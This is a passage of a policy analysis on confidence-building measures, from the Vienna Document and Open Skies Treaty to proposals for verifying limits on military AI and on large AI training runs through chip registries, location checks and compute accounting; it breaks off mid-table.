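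A small force can also be dangerous without breaking any rules. In a 2010 article on its website, the OSCE acknowledged that the deployments before the August 2008 war between Russia and Georgia had been too small to require observers. Russia's way of counting troops may be part of the reason. RUSI's *Zapad-2017* (2017) reports that Russia announced 8,000 troops for its Kavkaz-2008 exercise, held near Georgia the month before the war, but that official Russian sources later put the number at 15,000. An exercise with 15,000 troops requires observers, but one with 8,000 is too small even to require notice.

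The OSCE article suggested lowering the threshold for notice to the size of a reinforced brigade, which is a few thousand troops. That would cover more of the small deployments that matter in a local war, but a state that reports 75,000 troops as 12,500 could misreport a smaller force too. More inspections would make false counts riskier. Other countries tend to use up the three inspections a host must accept each year early on, which leaves none for the autumn, when Russia holds its largest exercises.

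### The weeks before the invasion of Ukraine

Several governments tried to use the Vienna Document in early 2022, as Russian forces gathered around Ukraine. The U.S. State Department (2023) sets out what happened:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10–21 January | Latvia asks to inspect an area near Bryansk. Russia accepts, then cancels, citing COVID-19 |
| 3 February | Belarus refuses a Latvian inspection, also citing COVID-19 |
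| 8 February | Belarus announces a joint exercise with Russia, to begin two days later, and invites only Latvia and Lithuania to observe its last three days |
| 11 February | Belarus says that the exercise is a snap exercise and also below the thresholds. Ukraine formally asks Russia to explain its military activities |
| 14 February | Russia replies that it is not conducting any activity it has to report |
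| 18 February | Russia stays away from a meeting called at Ukraine's request |
| 24 February | Russia invades |

The State Department checked the claim about the thresholds by counting battalion tactical groups, Russian units of about 750 soldiers and 18 artillery pieces. One force near the Russian city of Belgorod had 22 of these groups, which would normally mean about 16,500 soldiers and 396 artillery pieces. To stay below the thresholds for notice, the groups would have had to average no more than 409 soldiers and 11 artillery pieces each. Forces of similar size were in Belarus and Crimea, so all three forces would have had to be badly under strength.

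According to Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*, Russia argued that the rules on unusual military activities did not apply because it was not doing anything significant. But the rules set no minimum size for these activities. A country has to answer if another is worried about an unusual and militarily significant activity.

The requests did not get Ukraine the information it wanted, but other governments already knew roughly how large the Russian force was. At the 18 February meeting, recorded in the OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022), Ukraine estimated the force at between 126,500 and 150,000 troops. Canada pointed out that satellite images showed more units arriving while Russia said some were leaving. Governments mainly disagreed about whether Russia would use the force. American and British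 officials expected an invasion, French and German officials doubted it, and Ukraine's own leaders publicly played down the danger.

Russia's refusals were a warning sign of an attack, though not proof. A country that was only holding exercises could easily have calmed its neighbours by letting in a few inspectors. But governments may also refuse because they want to intimidate a neighbour without attacking it, which is what many people thought Russia was doing.

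Compliance with the rules has not recovered. The U.S. State Department (2025) reports that Russia did not send the required annual calendar of exercises in 2024. Russia said it refused to share data because other countries had suspended their own commitments towards it. Belarus invited observers to Zapad-2025, and American officers attended. Belarus declared about 7,000 troops on its territory, while President Putin said the whole exercise involved 100,000.

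### From Eisenhower's offer to the Open Skies Treaty

Overflights let a state see much more territory than a guided observer can. When Eisenhower proposed them in 1955, Khrushchev told him the plan was a way to spy on the Soviet Union. The exchange would have been unequal, because Soviet officials could already buy detailed maps of the United States, while the Soviet Union kept its own geography secret and had few long-range bombers to show. The United States began U-2 flights over the Soviet Union the following year.

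President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989, partly to test Gorbachev's talk of openness. In January 1990 a Canadian transport aircraft made a trial flight over Hungary, which was still in the Warsaw Pact. NATO and former Warsaw Pact countries signed the Open Skies Treaty in March 1992, but it did not come into force until January 2002, after Russia and Belarus ratified it.

A country that wanted to fly gave at least 72 hours' notice before its aircraft arrived, and the host then had at least 24 hours to study the route. The flight could go anywhere over the host's territory, and the host could change the route only for safety reasons. The host's officials inspected the sensors and flew with the visitors. The host could also require the visitors to use one of its aircraft. Each country had to accept a certain number of flights a year, from two for Portugal to 42 for the United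 States and the same number for Russia and Belarus together.

The treaty limited what the sensors could see:

| Sensor | Finest detail allowed |
|---|---|
| Photographic and video cameras | 30 cm |
| Infrared | 50 cm |
| Radar | 3 m |

At a resolution of 30 cm, analysts can tell a tank, which is about seven metres long, from a truck, but they cannot examine its electronics. On radar, the tank is only a spot or two, but the radar was still useful because it worked at night and through cloud.

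The visitors and the host both kept the images, and any other member could buy a copy. The images mattered most to countries without spy satellites. They also gave all members the same evidence, which they could discuss without revealing what their own satellites could do. By 2020, members had made more than 1,500 flights.

Disputes over where the aircraft could go weakened the treaty. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2015) reported that Russia was restricting flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and over Chechnya and parts of Georgia under Russian control. American critics also complained that Russian flights were photographing infrastructure that Russia might attack in a war. They objected that Russia gained more from the flights than the United States did, because the United States had better satellites.

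The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020. Russia then asked the other members to promise that they would not pass images of Russia to Washington. It was not satisfied with their answers and left in December 2021, ten weeks before it invaded Ukraine. The other members kept the treaty, but without the two countries whose rivalry had inspired it. Commercial satellites showed much of Russia's build-up before the invasion, so flights in 2022 might have added little beyond images that every member accepted as genuine.

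### Hotlines and incidents at sea

Leaders may also need to explain what their forces are doing before the other side reacts. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and Moscow broadcast some of its replies by radio to save time. The two governments set up a direct link in 1963. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, so each side had a written text to translate and consider. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to help it.

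A hotline works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US Secretary of Defense after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The message also has to reach the right people. In January 1995, Russian radar operators briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached them.

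The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships had been following each other closely, sometimes with guns trained on each other, and several had collided. The agreement forbade simulating attacks or shining searchlights at a ship's bridge, and required ships to stay clear of those launching aircraft. Naval officers from both sides met every year to discuss complaints in private. By American estimates, serious incidents fell from more than a hundred a year in the late 1960s to about forty a year by the mid-1970s.

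Relations were improving in the early 1970s, so the agreement may not deserve all the credit. But the two navies kept to it fairly well during the tense years of the early 1980s. It could not stop a deliberate confrontation. In 1988 Soviet warships rammed two ships that the United States had sent through waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage.

### Do these measures work only between states that already want calm?

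The invasion of Ukraine is strong evidence that they do. Russia planned an attack, so it refused inspections, boycotted the meetings and faced almost no extra consequences for doing so. Even the successes fit this view. The OSCE article says the Vienna Document and the treaty on conventional forces were an "anchor of stability" in the early 1990s, but Russia was weak then and wanted good relations with the West.

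Two states can want to avoid a war without being friendly. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the agreement on incidents at sea two weeks after American aircraft mined North Vietnam's main harbour, where Soviet ships were docked. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, American aircraft photographed the zone separating the Egyptian and Israeli armies and gave the results to both sides. Hungary and Romania agreed in 1991 to regular flights over each other's territory, despite a long dispute over Romania's treatment of its Hungarian minority. In each case, the two governments distrusted each other but had reason to fear a war that started by mistake.

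Zapad-2017 shows how an alarming story can spread when an exercise has too few observers. In December 2017 a German newspaper reported that the exercise had rehearsed a full invasion of northern Europe. The story spread widely, although the Carnegie Endowment points out that it was noticeably at odds with what the troops had done. Russia may have liked to look frightening. If it did not, its secrecy was a mistake, because more observers could have contradicted the story.

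It is hard to count the wars and false alarms that such measures prevented, because a misunderstanding cleared up early leaves little evidence. The *Liberty* message is one of the few cases in which both the danger and the remedy are on record, and even there nobody knows what Moscow would have done without it. These measures also deal mostly with the fear of an attack in the next few days or weeks. Observing an exercise or studying aerial photographs will do little to reassure a government that is worried about what its rival will build over the next ten years.

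## Reducing uncertainty about military AI systems

With military AI, a rival may worry less about how many drones a state has than about whether a person must approve each strike. That requirement can depend entirely on software, which the state can change overnight.

### What outsiders can and cannot see

| What a rival wants to know | What it can see from outside | What an inspector could add | How fast the owner could change it |
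|---|---|---|---|
| How many drones there are | Factories, bases and launches, though small drones are easy to hide | A count at declared sites | Weeks or months |
| How far they fly and what they carry | Size, flight tests and wreckage | Exact measurements | Months or years |
| Whether they choose their own targets | Very little | The software in the version on show | Hours |
| How well they work | Results in war | Results in trials | With each update |
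| Whether officers question an AI system's advice | Almost nothing | Records and interviews, if they are honest | At once, by an order |

Lamberth and Scharre note that outsiders may be able to see the sensors on an autonomous vehicle but not the algorithm that uses them. Even wreckage may not show whether a weapon chose its own target. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel identified the model but did not establish whether any of the drones had selected a target autonomously. The manufacturer said an operator must approve every attack.

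The owner may not know how its own system will behave in combat either. The American Patriot air defence system had been in service since the 1980s when, in March 2003, a Patriot battery in the Gulf shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew because the system had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile. An AI system that learns from data can fail in stranger ways when the enemy does something the data did not include.

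A state that has misjudged its own AI can mislead everyone with an honest declaration. This is a problem for Fearon's and Lindsey's theories of secrecy, which assume that a state knows its own strength and chooses whether to reveal it. Rhetoric about military AI adds to the confusion. Lamberth and Scharre suspect that much of it does not match what armed forces are buying, so a planner who takes it literally may overestimate a rival, as American analysts once did with Khrushchev's missiles.

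Better information might not slow the competition much. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins". A government that believes this will keep building military AI however much it knows about its rival's systems. Openness is more likely to prevent accidents and to stop one side from mistaking a malfunction for an attack.

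### Maven in the Iran war

States also reveal capabilities by using them. Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone video. The American company Palantir now supplies its main software, which brings together intelligence and helps officers choose targets. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

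That is about one target every 86 seconds, and any rival will have noticed. But the figure does not show how many targets analysts had picked before the war, how many strikes the same staff could have managed without AI, or how well Maven would work if an enemy jammed its communications. A Chinese planner who credits Maven with the whole total may overestimate the system.

The pace does not show how carefully people checked the targets either. If one officer spent ten minutes on each, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, which seven desks staffed around the clock could cover in a day. A single desk would have had an average of about a minute and a half per target. Outsiders do not know which case is closer to the truth.

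An American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic. The Next Web reported in June that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision but did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

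The war showed that American forces can attack very quickly with AI's help, but not how much of the speed, or of the error, came from the AI. The Pentagon presumably has records that would help answer this, but releasing them would also show Iran and others how American officers find their targets.

### What each measure shows and exposes

Governments and researchers have proposed several ways to reduce this uncertainty. They differ a good deal in what they would give away.

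| Measure | What it can show | What it exposes | How a state could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing doctrine and testing rules | What officers and engineers are supposed to do | Very little | Waive or ignore the rules |
| Sharing evaluation methods | How carefully a state tests its systems | Which failures it worries about | Use weaker tests in practice |
| Sharing red-team results | How one version fails | Weaknesses an enemy could exploit | Share only old or harmless failures |
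| Observers at trials | That a system can behave as its owner claims | Sensors, tactics and performance | Install different software for the visit |
| Marking or limiting autonomous systems | How many there are and what type | Where they are | Leave some unmarked |
| Records of human decisions | Who approved a strike, when and on what information | Intelligence sources and rules for choosing targets | Leave out or invent entries |
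| Incident notification | That the owner calls an event a mistake | That a system failed, and perhaps how | Call a deliberate act an accident |

Publishing doctrine is the easiest way for a country to reduce uncertainty about its military AI systems. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, updated in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and a review by senior officials before the development of some weapons. It also lets the Pentagon's second-ranking official waive the review when the military need is urgent, and a foreign government would probably not hear about a waiver. Published rules are still useful because they give a country's own lawyers, officers and legislators a standard to hold commanders to.

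A red team is a group that tries to make a system fail. Two governments can share red-team methods, such as testing whether a targeting system mistakes an ambulance with snow on its roof for an army truck, without revealing how their own systems performed. Sharing results is much riskier because a rival could exploit a flaw until the owner fixed it, which makes results closer to what Green and Long call clandestine capabilities. A sensible compromise is to share the methods, along with failures that the owner has already fixed.

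Observers may see no serious errors in a small number of trials, because such errors may be rare. Suppose a drone picks the wrong target once in every 100 attacks. Observers who watch 20 trials have about an 82 percent chance of seeing no mistakes. They would have to watch about 300 flawless trials to be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below one in 100, and the result would apply only to the software and conditions tested. Most hosts would not put on 300 trials for foreigners. Trials are better suited to checking simple claims, such as that the drone returns to base when it loses contact with its operator.

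Marking works best at sea in peacetime. If uncrewed ships carry an agreed signal, the captain of another ship knows that nobody is aboard to answer the radio, and the captain can keep clear. In a war the owner would switch the signal off, because it would help the enemy find the ship.

Incident notification is meant for the hours after something goes wrong. If an autonomous aircraft strays across a border, its owner can tell the other side before it decides that an attack has begun, much as President Johnson explained why American aircraft were heading for the *Liberty*. The owner doesn't have to reveal how the aircraft works, but it must admit the failure quickly, possibly before its own engineers understand it. The other side also has to believe the message, which is more likely if the government has reported embarrassing small incidents for years than if it sends its first message in the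 middle of a crisis.

### Why a promise of human control is hard to check

A promise to keep humans in control can mean only that a person presses a button before each strike, or it can mean that the person has enough time and information to disagree, and sometimes does. An army can meet the first standard without meeting the second. The magazine *+972* reported in 2024 that Israeli officers had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli military rejected this account and said that its analysts check every target independently.

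Records from military AI systems would help investigators establish what happened in an incident. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. A human, the ship's captain, made the decision. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but data recorded by the ship's combat system showed it climbing. Without that data, investigators would have had only the crew's mistaken account. But the navy was investigating itself, and a rival would want some assurance that nobody had edited the data.

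A system for recording decisions about AI-assisted strikes could work as follows:

1. For each strike, the software records what the AI recommended, what the officer saw, how long the officer took and what the officer decided.
2. The same day, the state gives a neutral body a digital fingerprint of the record, as in the cryptographic escrow that Harack and colleagues propose for lists of staff.
3. After a disputed strike, or for a random sample, the state opens the record to agreed inspectors.
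4. The inspectors check that the record matches its fingerprint.

This would prove that nobody had rewritten the record since handing over the fingerprint, but not that the record was originally true or that every strike had a record. The country under attack can independently check for missing records because it knows where it was hit. If it can document 1,000 strikes and the attacker has fingerprints for only 900, the attacker would have to explain the difference. This check would not work for a strike that left no identifiable trace, such as a cyberattack.

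Inspectors would also have to interpret the records. Suppose officers accepted 98 percent of the AI's suggestions. The AI may have been very accurate, or the officers may have stopped checking. An army could find out by planting false targets among the suggestions during exercises. If officers approved 18 of 20 false targets, their approval would be weak evidence that they had checked a suggestion. The more false targets they rejected, the stronger that evidence would be. Observers could watch such an exercise without seeing a real target list, although the host would probably send its best officers.

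The host could demonstrate that a drone does not attack without its operator by cutting the link between them. The result would apply only to that drone with its current software, and the host could load other software the next day. The demonstration is stronger evidence if the restraint is in the hardware, for example in a firing circuit that does not close without a signal from the operator. Inspectors could seal the circuit and check it again later.

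Hardly anyone expects governments to open their targeting records to an enemy during a war. They might open them afterwards, over a single incident, or let a neutral body examine them. They are even less likely to open their nuclear command systems. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Lamberth and Scharre think that a rival probably could not observe the role of AI in nuclear command, so this promise depends on each side's own strong interest in not handing the decision to a machine.

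### Can military AI be verified at all?

Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control succeeds when it is both desirable and feasible. States want to limit a weapon when it seems cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising and is not very useful in war. They accepted a ban on chemical weapons but not on nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible but also far more valuable. A limit is feasible when the rule is clear, armies can avoid breaking it by accident, others can check that they comply, and only a few countries have to agree.

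Accidents matter because each side's restraint depends on the other's. In 1940 Germany and Britain both avoided attacking each other's cities until August, when German bombers went off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the Blitz followed. An AI weapon that sometimes picks the wrong target could end an agreement in the same way, even if its owner meant to comply.

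Their conditions give roughly these results for four possible rules:

| Rule | Military value of what states give up | Clarity | Can others check? | Countries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human decides on any use of nuclear weapons | Low | Good | Hardly | Nine |
| A human approves every strike | High, if approval slows an army down | Poor | Only in part | Many |
| No armed small drones | Very high | Good | Largely, from wreckage and videos | Very many |
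| Autonomous ships keep a set distance from other ships | Low | Good | Yes, by radar | A few navies |

Lamberth and Scharre offer a ban on armed small drones as an example of restricting a feature that other states can observe instead of the one that worries them. Cold War treaties did the same by banning whole classes of missile, because a ban on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to verify. The reasoning is good, but it is probably too late for such a ban. Lamberth and Scharre also observe that weapons are easier to ban before armies depend on them, and both armies in Ukraine now depend on small drones.

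They suggest three other approaches. States could restrict the chips that AI needs. They could regulate behaviour that others can observe, such as how an uncrewed ship acts near other vessels, and leave the programming to each navy. Or they could let inspectors examine the software itself, with one of two safeguards against later updates. A device on each weapon could alert inspectors whenever the weapon's software changes, or engineers could build the permitted program into a chip that nobody can rewrite. Both safeguards have drawbacks. A harmless update just before a war might set off the alert and convince the other side that an attack was coming, and engineers couldn't fix faults in a program built into the chip.

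Sceptics can draw on the simpler form of Coe and Vaynman's condition for a deal, although it was not written with software in mind. A state that only has to switch on software it already has will succeed almost at once, so λ, the chance that an attempt succeeds in one period, is close to 1. The chance of detection then drops out of the condition, which becomes *S* ≥ *G* − *k*, where *S* is the savings from the deal, *G* is the value of the forbidden capability and *k* is the cost of the attempt. With the earlier invented numbers (*S* = 20, *k* = 2), a deal can hold only if the forbidden capability is worth no more than 22 to the cheater, however good the monitoring is. For a slow programme with λ at 0.1, perfect monitoring could support a deal over a capability worth up to 220.

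If anything, the model overstates how well verification works, because it assumes that everyone notices once a cheater has succeeded. A state could keep an illegal targeting mode secret until a war. The sceptics are therefore right about the most valuable capabilities. No inspection that armies are likely to accept could assure a government that its rival's drones will still wait for human approval before attacking when a war starts.

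The same calculation supports partial measures, though, because a deal can survive weak monitoring when cheating gains little. A navy gains very little by letting its uncrewed ships harass other navies in peacetime, and those navies will notice. Lamberth and Scharre recommend starting with an agreement on incidents between autonomous vessels, modeled on the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. The risk is that governments will stop there and cite rules about autonomous vessels as proof that they have dealt with military AI.

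### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026, before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. According to Lonergan, the Americans proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported on 26 September that, after the summit, the two governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications.

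The American statement, which Lonergan quotes, uses the Trump administration's preferred term, "super intelligence", and promises a dialogue whose next exchange "will occur by November 2026". The Chinese statement describes the two countries exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits and affirms that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan points out that none of this comes with verification or enforcement, and would treat it as confidence-building instead of arms control. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for making talks a habit before an emergency arises.

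On 10 November Bessent said that participants in the Shenzhen dialogue would share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing testing methods is a reasonable place to start because it is one of the safer measures.

This session may not have taken place. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither the official Chinese account of the meeting nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mention a separate session of the dialogue or a working channel. No other public account of one seems to have appeared by early December.

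AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Bessent on 20 November as saying that Trump and Xi agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

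These three promises differ in scope. The broadest would cover even a drone's decision to target a single truck. A president could keep the narrowest by personally ordering a war, even if machines decided every strike in it. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

The Chinese account is even vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article does not mention military decisions, and it presents the statement as Xi's view rather than an agreement between the two presidents. The Chinese government may accept Bessent's version but have chosen not to publish it. Until it says so, an American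 planner should not count on it. At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The Chinese and US militaries have also been talking. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) reports that officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review how well both sides had followed the existing rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. The Chinese summaries of these meetings do not mention AI, but the officers who already review encounters at sea each year would be the natural people to add a rule about uncrewed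 ships. They have agreed to meet again in 2027. The presidents are due to meet sooner, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a review conference in Geneva. The convention restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, and its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They gave a group of government experts until the end of 2028, starting in 2027, to draw up an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The parties will decide only afterwards whether it should be legally binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

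Campaigners count 98 states, a majority, that support a binding agreement on autonomous weapons or are open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and had settled on "elaborate" (AFP, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, while the Swiss government called the outcome a significant step forward.

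The legal form of limits may matter less than the argument over it suggests. Lamberth and Scharre find that legal status has had little effect on whether limits hold, because states mostly comply out of fear that others will retaliate in kind. They cite political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. This should worry supporters of a treaty that the United States and Russia might not join, because other countries' restraint would depend partly on restraint by those two.

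A ban on autonomous weapons could be easy to evade if it defines them too narrowly. Before the First World War, the European powers banned poison gas only in projectiles, and in 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. The UN describes autonomous weapons as ones that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. If a treaty banned only those, an army could comply by having an operator press a button to approve each attack and ordering the operator to approve them all. The ban on blinding lasers avoided a similar problem by covering any laser designed to blind people, whatever its power, and it has held so far. But that ban may be easier to keep, because armies have much less use for a laser that only blinds than for a drone that still works when the enemy jams its radio link.

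## Verifying limits on AI training and computing power

Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. For the largest and most powerful models, this takes thousands of specialised chips and several months, whereas an army can change a drone's software overnight. Many proposals for agreements on AI therefore focus on the chips and the data centres that house them.

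### Why the proposals start with chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares compute with the other things an AI developer needs. Electricity has so many uses that inspectors could not account for all of it, while algorithms and training data take up very little space. AI chips have few other uses and fill large buildings. They are also hard to make, and Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that produce the advanced ones.

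The same chips can do civilian and military work. A data centre may be used to answer students' questions and, later the same day, to sort satellite photographs for an army. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes an agreement that would allow each side to use its computers only for certain purposes, and compares verifying it to watching the gate of the Votkinsk missile factory. Verifying the use of chips is harder, because a rack of them can switch to a different job in seconds, whereas a missile stays the same size after it leaves the factory.

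### A duty to declare large training runs

Daley describes a possible agreement between the United States and China. Either country could train models of any size, but it would have to announce any training run above a set amount of computation and let the other side monitor it, so each would have warning of what the other was about to build. National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that reveal tampering. A jointly run technical secretariat would compare reports based on these records with chip inventories and other evidence, and ask for managed access if it found discrepancies.

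Daley does not set a threshold, so this example assumes one of 10^27 operations (single additions or multiplications). The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and developers might get 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, 300,000 H100s would reach the threshold in about 96 days.

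### Counting and locating the chips

Scher and Thiergart's simpler method needs no new technology. Each country reports its data centres and keeps a registry of who owns each AI chip and where it is. Inspectors look for a random sample of the listed chips, and cameras watch for anyone removing them. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought governments could set up a registry within a year. They thought it would be harder to find the millions of chips already sold, because they knew of no central record of those chips.

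If a registry lists 30 million chips and someone has moved 0.1 percent of them, or 30,000, to a secret site, inspectors who look for 3,000 chips chosen at random from the list have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. They would need roughly the same sample if the registry listed 60 million chips and the same share were missing, so checking declared chips takes fairly little work. But the chips need identification that is hard to copy, or the host could show inspectors the same chip twice. Inspectors also can't use the sample to detect chips that were never on the list.

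A server could also check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can make a chip seem farther away, but not closer. The chip signs its reply with a secret digital key, but anyone who extracted the key could use it in a decoy near the server and move the real chip.

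Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could protect their keys from a determined government, and thought better ones would take at least two years. A faster option is to put a separate security processor beside each AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. They estimated that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software to estimate a chip's location from response times, but customers choose whether to install it.

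Governments may not welcome verification features built into chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market, could be tracked or shut down from abroad. Nvidia denied that its chips had "backdoors". A treaty that relied on such features would require China to openly accept some of the capabilities its regulator was worried about.

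### Working out what the chips are doing

Inspectors also have to distinguish training from *inference*, running a finished model, for example to answer users' questions. One method, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, requires the operator to declare what it used its chips for. Inspectors then check whether enough chip time is unaccounted for to hide a large training run. They can repeat a random part of a declared job on computers that both sides trust and see whether the results match. They can also use power meters to check whether the chips drew more power than the declared jobs required.

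Much of this still needs research. Rival governments would have to build computers that both trust, and engineers would have to learn to recognise records designed to pass a partial check.

Small errors can also add up across sites. Suppose inspectors can account for 95 percent of chip time. At a data centre with 50,000 H100s, the other 5 percent would allow about 8 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, less than a hundredth of the threshold. Across 200 such data centres in one country, the unexplained time would allow 1.6 × 10^27 operations, which is above the threshold. The country would have to combine this time into one training run, so the accuracy inspectors need depends partly on how well training works when it is spread across many sites.

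Scher and Thiergart think one of the most promising ways to tell training from inference is to limit the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large updates to its weights, while chips that run a chatbot mainly send out text. Inspectors could require operators to divide chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a slow one to the outside.

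For a model with a trillion weights, one full exchange of updates might be 2 terabytes. Sending that over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours, and ordinary training requires many thousands of exchanges. The same connection could carry far more text than 128 chips can write. Scher and Thiergart think limiting connection speeds in this way would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

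However, the distinction between training and inference is becoming less clear. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems and rewarding the good attempts. Generating those attempts is inference, so chips behind a slow connection could do that part of training.

### Finding chips that nobody declared

A government could evade these checks by using chips that inspectors did not know about. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s. The total has grown quickly since, so the table assumes 30 million. It also assumes that the hidden chips work together at 40 percent of their maximum speed and that each H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling.

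| Share untracked | H100 equivalents | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10^27 | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30,000 | 9.3 × 10^25 | About 2 years and 8 months | 42 MW |
| 1% | 300,000 | 9.3 × 10^26 | 96 days | 420 MW |
| 5% | 1.5 million | 4.7 × 10^27 | 19 days | 2,100 MW |

A registry that missed one chip in a hundred would therefore miss enough for an illegal training run in just over three months. Newer chips use less power for the same work, so the sites could be smaller than the last column suggests.

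A gap of this size is plausible. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 performed as well as the H100, they could reach the threshold in about seven months.

Scher and Thiergart think searching for secret data centres might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but they would not rely on it. Smaller sites look much like ordinary data centres, and Baker and colleagues point out that a state could even build a secret data centre underwater. Both groups recommend tracking chips from the factory instead. Inspectors could also track the extreme ultraviolet machines that factories use to make the most advanced chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, produces these machines. However, Chinese factories have made AI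 chips for Huawei without them, so inspectors would need access to the factories too.

### When the numbers don't match

Suppose the chips at a declared data centre use 15 percent more electricity than its declared jobs should need. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly serious responses:

1. Ask for an explanation. A technician may have entered the wrong figures, for example.
2. Investigate that site more closely, by interviewing more of its staff and repeating more of its declared jobs.
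3. Let more people examine the code and data, starting with the operator's own employees.
4. Ask the host to turn off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation.
5. Impose part of the agreed penalty, so that a state cannot get away with a series of ambiguous violations.

Some false alarms are inevitable. If inspectors check 1,000 data centres every month and 1 percent of the checks give a false alarm, they will have ten a month to resolve. Most should end with the first step, because a shutdown would be very expensive for an innocent operator.

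Inspectors also have to act before training ends. Suppose an illegal run takes 90 days, operators report every 30 days, and the first two steps take five weeks. Inspectors would then confirm the violation within 65 days. If operators reported every 90 days, confirmation could take 125 days, and by then the developer would have finished the model and perhaps copied it. Daley points out that finding a violation this late provides information but no warning. He recommends continuous checks during training and penalties that increase in stages, such as extra inspections followed by a loss of market access.

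### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the checks into six layers. Each could in principle verify a whole agreement alone, so if one failed, the others might still catch a violation. They interviewed 18 experts and concluded that violators could probably evade the technical layers unless substantial further research is done to strengthen them.

| Layer | How it works | What exists now | What still needs work |
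|---|---|---|---|
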